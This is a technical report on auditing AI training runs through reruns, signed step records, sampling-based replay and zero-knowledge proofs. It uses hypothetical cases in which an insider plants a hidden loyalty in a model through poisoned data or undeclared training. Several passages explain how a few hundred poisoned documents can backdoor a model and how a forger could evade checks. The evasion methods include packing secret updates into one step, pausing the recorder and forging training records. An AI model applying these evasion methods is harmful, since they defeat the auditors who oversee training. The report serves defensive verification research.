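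Planting a backdoor may not take much data. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment in which 250 malicious documents, averaging about 1,150 tokens each, were enough to plant a backdoor in models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. If an insider added one document to each of 250 steps in a run like OPEN-1B's, which used 4.7 million tokens per step for most of training, each would make up about 0.02% of its step's text. Donaghy and colleagues warn that approximate checks could miss a backdoor for this reason. Srivastava and colleagues note that researchers have also forged training records that pass such checks.

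Some developers might offer an even looser standard, such as a rerun that gets similar benchmark scores. That would be almost useless against a loyalty that operates only in close contests. A tight limit on how much the weights may differ between runs is more useful, particularly for detecting a long stretch of undeclared training.

### How close the open projects come

Some developers publish nearly everything a rerun would need. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit, released Olmo 3 in versions with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters in November 2025, and an update, Olmo 3.1, in December. The material published for Olmo 3 includes the full training data, code, intermediate checkpoints and training logs, according to Interconnects' *Olmo 3*. On 30 November 2026, Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* announced five smaller models, with up to 2.7 billion parameters, for researchers with modest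 computing resources. The Marin and Apertus projects also publish their weights, data and recipes, according to Donaghy and colleagues.

Nobody appears to have exactly recreated the final weights of a full Olmo, Marin or Apertus run. Donaghy and colleagues say that anyone who followed one of these recipes would get a similar model with slightly different weights. A researcher can still study the published data, but can't use a rerun to prove that the developer trained only on that data.

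OPEN-1B comes closest to a training run that others can repeat and check. Gensyn has published the pretraining data, the code, the checkpoints and a hash for each step. Engineering problems interrupted the run several times, and after each restart the company compared the hashes of the repeated steps with the earlier ones. Replaying all 80,957 steps would take one processor of the type Gensyn used more than three and a half years. The company hopes that many volunteers will each verify a few steps and together cover them all. However, the release covers only pretraining, and an insider would find it easier to add examples in post-training. The calculations also depend on Gensyn's proprietary library, which an auditor would have to examine.

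### Full and partial reruns of a frontier model

A run at California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations is a reasonable basis for an estimate. An NVIDIA H100 processor can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak. In Gensyn's tests, ordinary training software achieved about 40% of this on a single machine with eight processors. At that rate, the run would take

10²⁶ ÷ (0.4 × 10¹⁵) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds ≈ 69 million processor-hours

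If an hour on one processor costs $2, a full rerun costs about $140 million and uses 100,000 processors for 29 days. The largest runs cost more, and *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) mentions frontier runs approaching $1 billion. The developer also has to use the repeatable method for the original run. With OPEN-1B's fivefold overhead, the original run and the rerun would cost $700 million each. With an overhead as small as DeepSeek reports, the two runs together would cost roughly twice as much as one ordinary run.

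Few regulators could routinely pay for that, but they could rerun part of the training. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that developers keep the data, settings and checkpoints from each large run, so that the developer and an inspector can retrain from them together. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests rerunning part of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak secrets.

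For Tern, this could work as follows:

1. Corvane gives the regulator hashes of its code, data and checkpoints.
2. The regulator then picks a stretch of the run, for instance at random.
3. Corvane brings the code, the data for that stretch and the checkpoint from its start to the data centre in encrypted form.
4. Both sides inspect the machines and cut their outside connections.
5. The machines confirm the hashes of these files, rerun the stretch and hash the resulting weights.
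6. The regulator learns only whether this hash matches that of Corvane's next checkpoint, and both sides watch the staff erase the machines.

The data centre could be much smaller than the original cluster. Salpekar and colleagues report that a normal step takes about 20 seconds on their largest systems. If 1,000 processors of the same type did the work of 100,000, each standing in for 100 in turn, such a step would take about 33 minutes, and 100 steps would take a little over two days. This assumes that the software can preserve the original order of additions, as Gensyn's does on a much smaller scale.

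Scher and Thiergart call a mutually trusted data centre "a tall order". Corvane would worry that the regulator might copy its weights, and the regulator would worry that Corvane had rigged the machines to report a match. But Scher and Thiergart have rival governments in mind, each with skilled hackers. A national regulator dealing with a company in its own country has an easier task, because it can choose the building, send inspectors and prosecute anyone who interferes.

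An exact rerun would expose Case C if it covered the undeclared steps, because the declared data would not produce the recorded weights. In Case D, the rerun would process the same poisoned examples in the same order and produce identical weights, with the same preference for Orrin. Donaghy and colleagues acknowledge that exact replay does not remove a model's biases, but say it lets an auditor be certain which biases may be present. That is true only in a limited sense, because the auditor would know exactly which documents the model had learned from but would still have to find the few hundred poisoned ones. The dataset to search could be as large as OPEN-1B's published data, which contains 332 million documents.

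## Checking that the weights came from the declared training run

Few regulators could pay to repeat a frontier training run in full. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) points out that a government that reran everything would spend as much on computing as all the developers it audited combined. An affordable check therefore has to start from a training record, which is the developer's log of the run, with checkpoints and identifiers for the data. The auditor checks that the record is consistent and reruns a small part of the training.

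They also require the check to almost always accept an honest record and almost always reject one that names the wrong dataset, even if the developer had plenty of time and computing power to prepare the false record. The recorded steps must therefore lead from each checkpoint to the next, and the developer must be unable to find a second dataset that produces the same weights. Otherwise, Corvane could train Tern on one dataset and pass the check with a record that names another.

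### Why developers have to keep the record as they train

An auditor cannot tell from finished weights what data produced them. The crudest way to forge a training record is to claim that Tern's finished weights were the random starting weights of a run with no steps. An auditor would detect this, but a forger can make a more convincing record by exploiting the way training averages over examples.

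Each step uses the average gradient of a batch of b examples. Large batches from the same source have similar averages, so two batches with no document in common can move the weights to almost the same place. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) puts a number on this. Let σ² measure how much the gradient varies from one example to another, and let v = σ²/(b · ε²), where ε is a small distance. If the forger has n other batches to choose from, the chance that at least one of them gives a step within 2ε of the original is at least

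(1 − v)(1 − vⁿ)

With v = 0.1 and ten batches, the chance is already 90%, and it approaches 100% as the batches get larger.

*Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) describes how a developer could deny having trained on a document. The developer takes the true training record and removes the batch that contained the document, then assembles many random batches from the remaining data and keeps the one whose training step ends closest to the recorded checkpoint. If the auditor mistakes the remaining error for an ordinary difference between chips, the altered record becomes evidence that the model was never trained on the document.

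Suliman and colleagues found that these errors were often several orders of magnitude larger than the differences between honest repetitions of the same step. An auditor who first measures those differences and sets the tolerance no higher would therefore catch the forgeries. The researchers also conjecture that finding a usable batch with exactly the same gradient may be infeasible even for simple models. But these findings mainly concern the forging methods known at the time, and someone who forges a record after the run can take as long as they like to find a better one.

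The developer should therefore commit to each batch and its result during the run, before anyone knows which steps the auditor will rerun. Under the protocol in *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), the developer first seals the record by giving the auditor a hash that covers all of it. A public source of random numbers then determines which steps to rerun. The paper warns that sealing prevents later edits but does not make the entries true, so the auditor still has to recompute some of them.

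### Proof-of-learning and proof-of-training-data

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) introduced the idea of checking a training record by sampling. The method was designed to settle disputes over who owns a model and to let a company distribute training across machines it did not trust. The trainer logs checkpoints and the examples in each batch, and a verifier reruns training for some of the intervals between checkpoints. Later research found that dishonest trainers could construct records that passed these checks.

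The method also addresses a different kind of cheat. Jia and colleagues aimed to make faking a training record take at least as much computation as honest training, which would deter a thief who stole the weights to avoid that computation. Corvane's insider instead wants to hide part of a real training run that the company has already done.

Choi and colleagues set out to catch developers of this kind. They begin by taking away the trainer's freedom to choose the starting weights and the order of the data. The trainer hashes every example, joins the hashes together with a number r of its own choosing, and hashes the result to get a seed:

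s = Hash(Hash(d₁), Hash(d₂), …, Hash(dₐ), r)

Public random-number generators turn s into the starting weights and the data order, and the auditor can repeat the calculation. Changing one comma in one document would change both, so Corvane can't pick a starting point close to the weights it wants. It also can't easily design an example to push the weights in a chosen direction, because it would need to know the weights when that example comes up, and those weights depend on the example.

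The auditor then tests whether the model remembers the declared data at the right time. A model that has just trained on a text usually predicts it a little better than similar text it has never seen. For an example d and weights W, the memorisation score is

M(d, W) = average error on unseen text − error on d

Choi and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 for 18,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 1,000. On average, each data segment's memorisation score peaked at the checkpoint immediately after the model trained on it, then faded. The effect was clearer in a 1-billion-parameter model than in a 70-million-parameter one, which is encouraging for larger models. However, it seemed weaker near the end of training, when each step changes the weights less.

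The test needs about 1% of the examples. For each segment, the auditor computes errors on that sample at two checkpoints, plus errors on equally large samples of unseen text and of the training data as a whole. Computing an error takes about a third as much work as a training step on the same text, so the four sets of errors take 4 × 1% × ⅓, or about 1.3%, of the computation used for training.

This exposes several kinds of major false claims about a training run. In one simulation, the record switched from one training run to another after the ninth checkpoint. The weights changed abruptly, and the model after the switch had not memorized the text it was supposedly trained on before the switch. The forger could hide the abrupt change by inserting blends of the two sets of weights as fake checkpoints, but the blends had not memorized the declared text either. A similar test can reveal that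 a developer skipped some of the data it declared.

**Undeclared additions** are much harder to find, because the auditor can't test whether the model memorised a document that nobody has listed. When Choi and colleagues secretly added 5% of programming text to one segment, the memorisation scores looked normal, but the weights moved unusually far, and rerunning the segment confirmed the discrepancy. They acknowledge that a modest addition to a few segments would escape detection and the method can't yet detect backdoors.

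The 250 malicious documents in the experiment that Banerjee and Aarne cite total about 287,500 tokens. Each segment of the GPT-2 run contained about 490 million tokens, so even if all 250 documents went into one segment, they would add only 0.06% to it. The smallest addition Choi and colleagues tested was about 85 times larger.

Nor does the method cover reinforcement learning, because there is no complete dataset to hash in advance.

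### Recording every step

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, published a system in September 2026 that makes undeclared additions much harder to hide. They designed it for machine-learning research, where reviewers can rarely afford to repeat an expensive experiment. A recorder runs beside the training program and writes an entry for every step:

1. Before the step, the recorder takes fingerprints of the weights, the optimiser state and the batch. The optimiser state mostly consists of running averages of past gradients, which the training program uses to decide how far to move each weight.
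2. The training program updates the weights, and the recorder takes fingerprints of the new weights and the new optimiser state.
3. The recorder derives a random number from these fingerprints and the previous entry. With a set probability, 1% in the main tests, it selects the step for replay.
4. If it selects the step, it restores the earlier weights, runs the declared update program on the same batch and compares the results.
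5. It adds a hash of the previous entry, signs the new entry and retires the signing key.

Each entry contains a hash of the one before, so changing an old entry breaks the chain from that point on. The trainer also can't find out whether a step will be replayed until its result is already in the record.

**The weight fingerprint** has to be fast. For OPEN-1B, Gensyn hashed the whole training state at every step. Donaghy and colleagues report that this took about six seconds each time and cut the cluster's speed from 217,400 to 169,400 tokens a second, mainly because the software had to copy the weights off the graphics processors. Liu and Sharma instead multiply each matrix of weights θ by a much narrower matrix Q of fixed random numbers and hash the smaller result:

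fingerprint = Hash(θ · Q)

If Q had only one column, an insider could raise one weight and lower another so that the product stayed the same. With ℓ columns, any change to a row of weights that leaves the product the same has to alter at least ℓ + 1 of them.

Because Q is public, an insider can look for changes to the weights that leave the product unchanged. Liu and Sharma tested this on a 100-million-parameter model, training it to behave differently on certain texts while trying to keep the fingerprint the same. The fingerprint still detected every altered model they reported, but a more patient attacker might succeed.

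**The data fingerprint** lets an auditor ask whether a passage was in the training data. Besides hashing the whole batch, the recorder computes a short hash of every run of L consecutive tokens, where L is fixed. The auditor hashes the passage the same way and looks for a match. A match shows at which step the model trained on the passage, and the lack of one is evidence that it never did. Corvane could answer such questions without handing over its dataset. But the auditor needs the exact wording, because changing one word in every run of L tokens would prevent a match.

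Liu and Sharma tested the system on models with between 100 million and 2 billion parameters. They simulated attacks by substituting, adding and removing training text while the recorder replayed 1% of the steps. The system detected nearly every attack that used as much text as earlier research had found necessary for effective poisoning. In the reference run, a 2-billion-parameter model on two graphics processors, recording increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. These increases are modest, but the larger DeepSeek-V4 model has about 800 times as many parameters as the reference model, and a frontier run uses thousands of processors that often fail.

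### Why fingerprints and replay need each other

Suppose an insider pauses the recorder between steps 5,000 and 5,001, trains Tern on text praising Orrin, and then lets the declared run continue. Every recorded step is still correct, because the training program performs the declared calculation at step 5,001, even though it starts from the altered weights. Xia and colleagues point out more generally that an altered state can affect everything after it without making any later step invalid. An auditor could therefore replay every step from its recorded starting point and find nothing wrong, if they didn't check that each step started with the weights the previous step produced.

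An auditor can find the gap by comparing fingerprints. The weights at the start of step 5,001 should have the same fingerprint as those at the end of step 5,000, and the auditor can compare every such pair without rerunning anything. But matching fingerprints don't show that a step used the declared batch. The insider could train on different text within step 5,000 and record the result as though it came from the declared text. The fingerprints would still match the neighbouring entries, so the auditor could detect the substitution only by replaying the step.

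### How many false steps a random check catches

If the recorder replays each step with probability p, and k of the recorded steps are false, the chance that it replays at least one false step is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

| False steps | 1% of steps replayed | 5% replayed | 20% replayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| **10** | 10% | 40% | 89% |
| **100** | 63% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| **300** | 95% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
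| **460** | 99% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

The formula does not include the length of the run, so replaying 1% of a run has a 95% chance of hitting at least one of 300 false steps whether the run has 50,000 steps or a million.

The chance of detection, however, depends heavily on whether the auditor can pick individual steps. In a run of 80,000 steps with a checkpoint every 100, an auditor who had to rerun whole stretches between checkpoints could check only eight of them with the same 1% budget. If the 300 false steps filled three neighbouring stretches, the auditor would have only a 3% chance of choosing at least one of them. Liu and Sharma can sample single steps with little computation because the recorder replays them during training, when the earlier state is still available.

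The formula gives a lower chance of detection in short runs, because there are fewer steps for the insider to falsify and fewer for the auditor to replay. Xia and colleagues calculate that checking ten steps of a 200-step run has a 5% chance of catching a single false step and a 41% chance of catching at least one of ten. For a 90% chance of catching a single false step, the auditor would have to check 180 steps. Fine-tuning runs are often short enough to replay completely, and auditors should do so if they have the resources.

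### Putting all the tampering in one step

An insider who understands the formula would try to keep k small. If 250 poisoned documents go into 250 different steps, replaying 1% of the steps has a 92% chance of catching at least one. If they all go into one step, the chance falls to 1%. The reassuring detection rates that Liu and Sharma report come from attacks spread evenly over the run.

One ordinary step might not teach the model much. In a run like OPEN-1B's, the 250 documents would make up about 6% of the step's text and would appear only once. But an insider who controls the training program could carry out hundreds of secret updates and record the final result as one step, because the recorder takes fingerprints only before and after the step. The formula would count all of those updates as one false step.

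The auditor's best response is to look for steps that moved the weights unusually far, as Choi and colleagues did to find their added data. If the insider makes a large change in one step, it may attract attention, but spreading the change over many steps gives the auditor more chances to catch it by replaying random steps. How easily the insider can avoid both checks depends on how small a change is enough to install a loyalty, which nobody has established for a model like Tern.

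Xia and colleagues tested how well such warning signs work. For each step of a fine-tuning run, the trainer reports the model's error and how far the weights moved. The auditor ranks the steps by how unusual these figures are and concentrates replays on the top 15%. In tests on a 7-billion-parameter model, this top group contained 9 of the 15 steps where the trainer had secretly quadrupled the step size, but only 1 of the 15 where it had skipped the update.

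On a smaller model, this targeting cut audit time by 49% and 67% in two tests where the false steps tended to stand out, and increased it by 38% where they did not. A dishonest trainer can also report smooth figures. It therefore makes sense to choose some steps at random and others because they look suspicious, and to measure the distance between saved checkpoints independently.

### Who does the replaying

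In *Training Witnesses*, the recorder runs the replays on the developer's own machines, and the auditor reads the signed results. This keeps the dataset private, but the auditor has to trust the recorder. In *ReplayAudit*, the auditor reruns the chosen steps independently and must see the weights, checkpoints and batches those steps require.

Xia and colleagues demonstrated this on a 7-billion-parameter model that they fine-tuned for 100 steps. They planted a false error figure, a false report of how far the weights had moved and a skipped update. In a random audit of ten steps, the first seven passed and the eighth failed because the trainer had reported that the weights did not move, but the replay showed that they did. The audit stopped there, before reaching the skipped update, which a separate targeted check caught. The random audit took about 145 seconds, compared with 363 for training.

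| | Proof-of-training-data | Training Witnesses | ReplayAudit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What the developer records** | Data, settings and checkpoints | Fingerprints at every step | Hashes at every step, and checkpoints |
| **Who reruns steps** | The auditor | A recorder on the developer's machines | The auditor |
| **What the auditor sees** | Everything in the record | Fingerprints, starting weights and final weights | The model, checkpoints and batches needed for replay |
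| **Largest model tested** | 1 billion parameters, for the memorisation test | 2 billion | 14 billion, fine-tuning a small adapter |
| **Reported cost** | 1.3% of the training computation, plus reruns | At most 1.19 times the time and 1.11 times the memory, in the reference run | 13–50% more training time at 7 billion parameters, plus reruns |

Nearly all the extra training time in *ReplayAudit* comes from making the calculations repeatable. The hashing and record-keeping added less than 1%. A developer that already trains with repeatable calculations, as DeepSeek does, could start keeping such a record with little additional training time.

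An independent replay also fixes a weakness in *Training Witnesses*. When the recorder in that paper replays a step, it compares the weights' fingerprints, the full optimiser state and one weight chosen at random. If an insider altered 5% of the weights without changing the fingerprint or the optimiser state, a replay would have a 5% chance of picking an altered weight. With 1% of steps replayed, the overall chance of detection would be 0.05%. An auditor who recomputes the step exactly can compare every weight.

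### What the auditor has to assume

The verifier must know how **the starting weights** were trained. Liu and Sharma give the verifier the initial weights and optimiser state, but make no claim about what those weights contain. If Tern's declared run started from an earlier model that was already loyal to Orrin, every recorded step could be correct and Tern could still be loyal to Orrin. Corvane would have to supply records for every earlier run, back to the one that started from random weights. If it built Tern on another company's model, it may not have those records.

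**The recorder** must produce records that the trainer cannot forge. Banerjee and Aarne ask developers for tamper-proof logs, but a log on Corvane's machines is only tamper-proof if the people who run those machines can't alter it. Liu and Sharma hide the recorder's signing keys inside deliberately obscured software and assume the trainer can't extract or imitate them. They asked an AI agent running Kimi K3 to forge a record, and it failed after eight hours. They do not claim the software is fully secure, and a state intelligence service or a determined chief executive could try for much longer.

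Hardware could provide stronger evidence. Shavit proposes that firmware on AI chips occasionally save a copy of the weights in the chip's memory. An inspector would later examine a random sample of chips and ask the developer for a training record that explains each copy. Corvane's insider might be able to falsify the company's log, but would also have to defeat the chip's security or hope that it never saved a copy at a revealing moment. Many chips already in data centres lack the necessary security features, so running the recorder in a trusted execution environment, like those that can protect a live service, might be quicker.

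Restarts must also be visible. Otherwise, an insider could discard every attempt in which the recorder replayed a false step and keep trying until one passed. Liu and Sharma prevent this by registering each attempt and treating an abandoned run as a failure. That would be too strict for a large cluster where hardware fails several times an hour. A practical version would have to let the run resume from a registered checkpoint and keep the entries for abandoned attempts, so an auditor could see how often the run had restarted and whether restarts tended to follow replays.

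Everything that affects the weights must go through the recorder. In *Training Witnesses*, the record includes a hash of the program that performs each update, and the program's size is limited so that nobody can hide a large dataset inside it. But 250 poisoned documents take up only about a megabyte of text, so they might still fit. The record can also show that every step used the same program without revealing what the program does. An auditor looking for a loyalty should therefore read the program, because one that secretly rewards praise for Orrin would pass every replay.

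In reinforcement learning, the record would also have to cover the software that generates and scores the answers, because replaying the weight updates does not check where the answers and scores came from.

### Case C

Suppose the secret training in Case C takes 300 extra steps, and the recorder replays 1% of all steps. The result of this check depends on where the insider puts the extra steps.

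If the insider pauses the recorder and trains between two recorded steps, the fingerprints on either side of the gap don't match and the auditor rejects the record. Training after the last entry fails too, because the fingerprint of Tern's final weights isn't in the record. The insider could instead record the 300 steps with innocent-looking batches in place of the real ones, but would then have a 95% chance of being caught.

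A developer trying to hide extra training would do best to pack it all into one recorded step. Replaying random steps would catch this only 1% of the time, so the auditor would have to notice the unusually large change in the weights. The step would also take much longer than the steps around it, which might show up in the cluster's ordinary logs.

These odds apply to an engineer who can change the training program but not the recorder. A chief executive who can order staff to replace the recorder and get a valid signature for the replacement could produce a false record with no visible gaps. The auditor should therefore get the recorder from someone outside Corvane and check its signature against a version that outsiders have examined.

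A rejected record, like a failed rerun, could result from an innocent fault. But the auditor now knows which step to investigate and can ask Corvane for the batch, the machine logs and the names of the people who had access at the time.

### Case D

Case D passes both this check and an exact rerun because the poisoned examples are in the declared data, so every recorded step is true. Xia and colleagues state that their method is not meant to catch harmful data that the developer has committed to.

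The record can still help once someone has a suspicion. If a contractor came forward with one of the sample bid comparisons they had written for Corvane, the auditor could hash the text and find the step at which Tern trained on it. Corvane could not then plausibly deny having used it, and the auditor could trace the batch to its source file and the person who approved it. Without such a tip, the auditor wouldn't know what text to look for.

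## Proving a training run without revealing it

An auditor who replays training steps has to see the weights, checkpoints and batches those steps used. Few developers would give these to a rival or a foreign government, and many would hesitate to give them to their own regulator, because anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. A zero-knowledge proof of training could let Corvane show that Tern came from the declared run while keeping its data and weights on its own machines.

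Such a proof has to meet three conditions: an honest developer can convince the verifier, a dishonest one almost never can, and the verifier learns nothing except that the claim is true. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines the third condition using a simulator that doesn't know the secrets. If the simulator can produce messages that nobody can tell apart from the developer's, then the developer's messages don't reveal the secrets.

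### One update, step by step

Take a model with a single weight w, which multiplies an input x by w to predict a number y. If w = 3, x = 2 and y = 2, the model predicts 6, which is 4 too high. Let the step size be 1/8. Corvane commits to w, x, y, the new weight w′ and three intermediate results, then proves that four equations hold among these hidden numbers:

a = w · x (the forward pass: 6 = 3 · 2)

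e = a − y (the error: 4 = 6 − 2)

g = e · x (the backward pass, which gives the gradient: 8 = 4 · 2)

8w′ = 8w − g (the update: 16 = 24 − 8)

The new weight is 2, so the prediction falls from 6 to 4. To save work, the verifier picks a random number r and Corvane proves one combined equation:

(a − wx) + r(e − a + y) + r²(g − ex) + r³(8w′ − 8w + g) = 0

If all four equations are true, every bracket is zero and so is the sum. If any is false, at most three values of r can make the sum zero. Liao and colleagues work with about 2²⁵⁴ possible numbers, so a false update has practically no chance of passing.

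In a real model, most of the equations describe matrix multiplications, which a prover can handle efficiently as large sums. Activation functions are harder because they are not plain arithmetic. A common one, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. *zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) splits each input z into its size m and a sign s, which is 1 for positive numbers and 0 for negative ones. Then z = m(2s − 1), the output is m · s, and the backward pass multiplies the incoming gradient by s. For z = −7, m is 7 and s is 0, so the output and the gradient passed back are both 0. The same operations recur in every layer and every training step, so zkDL stacks them and proves many together.

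Corvane chains the steps by using the commitment to w′ from one update as the commitment to w in the next, so nobody can insert extra training between them. A long run would still produce many separate proofs. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem with a system called Kaizen. Each Kaizen proof covers the current step and also shows that a valid proof exists for the previous step, so the verifier needs only the last one. According to *Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Verifiable Decentralized Machine Learning in Communication Network* (2023), Kaizen is 43 times faster than other ways of chaining proofs and uses 224 times less memory.

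### What the verifier learns

A regulator who checks a complete proof learns that the agreed procedure, applied to the committed data and starting weights, produces the committed final weights, without seeing any of the weights, documents or gradients. The result applies to the version of Tern that customers use only if the committed final weights are the ones whose hash the live server reports.

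Proofs of training usually don't hide the training procedure. zkDL assumes that the developer and the verifier have agreed on the network's structure, the number of steps and the learning rate. Balan and colleagues point out this limitation and note that the training process is often a trade secret. A frontier developer might object to revealing its methods as strongly as to revealing its data.

As with a training record, the starting weights could already be loyal to Orrin, so Corvane would have to prove every earlier run too. The proof would also be valid for any data that Corvane commits to, including in Case D.

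### Measured costs

Researchers have proved complete updates only for small networks. For language models, they have proved the training of adapters, which leaves the main weights fixed. IACR (2023), the cryptographers' association, hosts the abstract of an early version of zkDL, which the table lists separately. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) also ties each batch to a committed list of data sources, with a quota for each source.

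| System | Model | What the cost covers | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **zkDL, early version** | 200 million parameters | One update | Under 1 minute |
| **zkDL** | 10 million | One update on 64 small images | Under 1 second |
| **Kaizen** | 10 million | One update on 16 small images | About 220 times less efficient than replay with recorded rounding |
| **zkLoRA** | 3–13 billion, adapter only | One update on one example | 122–249 seconds, plus 156–554 seconds for commitments |
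| **Verifiable Fine-Tuning** | Size not reported, adapter only | One update at 2,048 tokens | 16.8–31.2 seconds |

The comparison for Kaizen comes from Srivastava and colleagues, who developed the replay method. The figures for Verifiable Fine-Tuning are hard to interpret without knowing the size of the main model.

Xia and colleagues measured zkLoRA again, under its newer name, VeriLoRA. With a 7-billion-parameter model and a 2,048-token example, proving one update took 253 seconds, about 11,000 times as long as the update itself. A 13-billion-parameter model took 327 seconds and needed more than 40 gigabytes of processor memory. Proofs are slow partly because AI chips are built for 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, while many proof systems use numbers about 256 bits long. The prover must also account for every intermediate value, which takes about 2.9 terabytes in total for one update of a 7-billion-parameter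 model. This fits on one processor only because the software handles the layers one at a time.

Some researchers prove facts about the resulting model instead of every step of its training. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) bases the proof on how close the finished model is to the best possible fit. Xia and colleagues also list a 2026 system, zkLLMPoT, which proves that a checkpoint reaches a claimed objective on inputs the auditor chooses. The computation it needs doesn't depend on the length of the run, and one audit of a 13-billion-parameter model took 131 seconds for the operations it covered. These proofs are weaker evidence about allegiance than a proof of the whole run, because a loyal Tern and an honest one could both do well on ordinary inputs.

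### From ten million parameters to a trillion

A frontier model with a trillion parameters would be 100,000 times the size of zkDL's 10-million-parameter network. On the naive assumption that proving time grows in proportion to the number of parameters and nothing else changes, one second per update would become 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours. Proving a run of 80,000 updates one at a time would then take roughly 250 years.

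This is an illustration, not a forecast. Corvane could prove many updates at once on different machines, which would shorten the wait but not reduce the work. But a frontier update processes millions of tokens, far more than 64 small images. The early version of zkDL took up to a minute for 200 million parameters, which extrapolates to as much as 83 hours. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports an estimate that proofs would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000. At that rate, proving a $100 million run would cost $50 trillion.

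Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, argue that such figures reflect how earlier systems work rather than a fundamental limit. They describe a design for a run like that of Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters, on a budget of $100 million. They estimate that the design would add 2–10% to the cost of training and that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months.

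Under this design, the developer commits to the data, the starting weights and a private description of the training procedure. During the run, its processors publish hashes of six intermediate results per layer at every step, and separate devices hash the traffic between machines. The auditor then chooses which part of the run to check. The developer reruns that part on ordinary processors and proves that the results match the hashes.

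Peigné and colleagues estimate that proving one complete step would take 1,024 processors about seven hours and cost $14,000. Naive extrapolation gives 11 hours for a model of this size, so faster proofs account for only a small part of the saving. Most of it comes from proving very little of the run. Their example budget of $326,000 pays for proofs of 10 complete steps out of 100,000, plus about 10,600 smaller checks. Proving every step would cost $1.4 billion, 14 times as much as the training.

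Even a "complete" step is a sample. For most matrix multiplications, the proof covers 4,605 randomly chosen entries of the result. If 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing them all is

0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵ ≈ 10⁻²⁰

If only one of a result's 33 million entries is wrong, sampling has about a 0.014% chance of finding it. Without sampling, each step would take roughly 100,000 times as much proving.

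The estimate also depends on repeatable arithmetic. Earlier systems convert the model to whole numbers and prove a slightly different calculation from the one the processors did. Peigné and colleagues want to prove the processors' actual rounding, so the training must be repeatable bit for bit. They measured a slowdown of 1.6–8.2% for a 7-billion-parameter model on eight processors, and this slowdown accounts for most of the overhead they project for the much larger run. They also expect between 100 and 1,000 silent hardware errors in such a run. Each would look like tampering if the auditor happened to check it.

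Much of the system doesn't exist yet. The paper lists 13 open problems and considers the riskiest to be producing a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass in processors' native arithmetic, which nobody has done even for a language model with a million parameters. Failure would mean redesigning the protocol. The design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Proving where the starting weights came from also needs further work.

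### Would the cheaper design catch a hidden loyalty?

Peigné and colleagues mainly want to enforce limits on computing power, where cheating tends to happen on a large scale. A developer that secretly doubles its data has to use undeclared text in half its steps, so seven random checks have a 99% chance of exposing it. They estimate that such an audit would cost $15,000–25,000.

An insider working for Orrin might need far fewer steps. Checking 1,000 random steps out of 100,000 has a 95% chance of catching the secret training in Case C if it replaces the declared text in 300 steps, but only a 1% chance if it is all in one step. Replaying 1% of a run gives the same odds. These checks could be cheap, because Corvane only has to show that each step's whole batch matches the committed data. If the insider tampered with another part of the calculation, the auditor might need complete proofs, and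 1,000 of them would cost $14 million.

An auditor replaying the run could look for a step that moved the weights unusually far. Here the auditor sees only hashes, so Corvane would have to prove separately that no step exceeded an agreed distance. The description of the training procedure is hidden too, but the program that checks the proofs is public and rejects any operation outside a fixed list, so an insider has fewer ways to add a secret reward than in ordinary training code.

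### Training on attested hardware

Trusted execution environments can keep the data secret with less computation. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues explain in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) that this hardware can conceal the inputs and the program while certifying that the program produced the output. Corvane could load encrypted data into protected machines, which would sign a statement linking the hashes of the data, program and starting weights to the hash of the finished weights.

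Xia and colleagues describe a system for fine-tuning that needs protected hardware only for the audit. The developer commits to intermediate results during ordinary training, and the protected hardware later reruns a random sample of the work. The system added 11–36% to training time, compared with the roughly 11,000-fold overhead of proving an adapter update. For a model with 14 billion parameters, it required 179–304 gigabytes of storage per 2,048 examples.

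In return, the verifier has to trust the chip maker and whoever has physical access to the machines. Peigné and colleagues consider this a serious weakness for international agreements, because only a few companies make the chips. They expect that new chips designed for verification would take six to ten years to reach regulators. A national regulator checking a domestic company may find this trust acceptable, especially if it already relies on the same chips to protect its own secrets.

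Another option is to rerun a sample of the work on machines with no outside connection. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* tentatively ranks this first and zero-knowledge proofs second, in case they mature. The advantage of a proof is that the data never has to leave the developer's building.

### Proving something about hidden data

Once Corvane has committed to its dataset, it can also prove facts about the contents. Let D be the hidden dataset and F a scan that both sides have agreed on, such as a program that counts the examples praising a named supplier. Corvane runs the scan privately, publishes the result v and proves that

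F(D) = v

for the same D that it used in training. Peigné and colleagues suggest proving that a public classifier flags less than a certain fraction of the data. To save work, their version runs the classifier on a random sample and estimates the fraction from that.

Sampling is a poor way to look for a loyalty. If 250 poisoned documents are hidden among 332 million, the size of OPEN-1B's dataset, a sample of 10,000 has less than a 1% chance of including one. But proving a scan of all the data takes a lot of computation. Xia and colleagues list a system called DeepProve that can prove 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2, a language model that is very small by current standards. At that speed, one server would need about 100 days to scan 50,000 example conversations of 500 tokens each, and over 4,000 years for a pretraining set of 400 billion tokens. Proving a simple search for a name would take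 much less computation.

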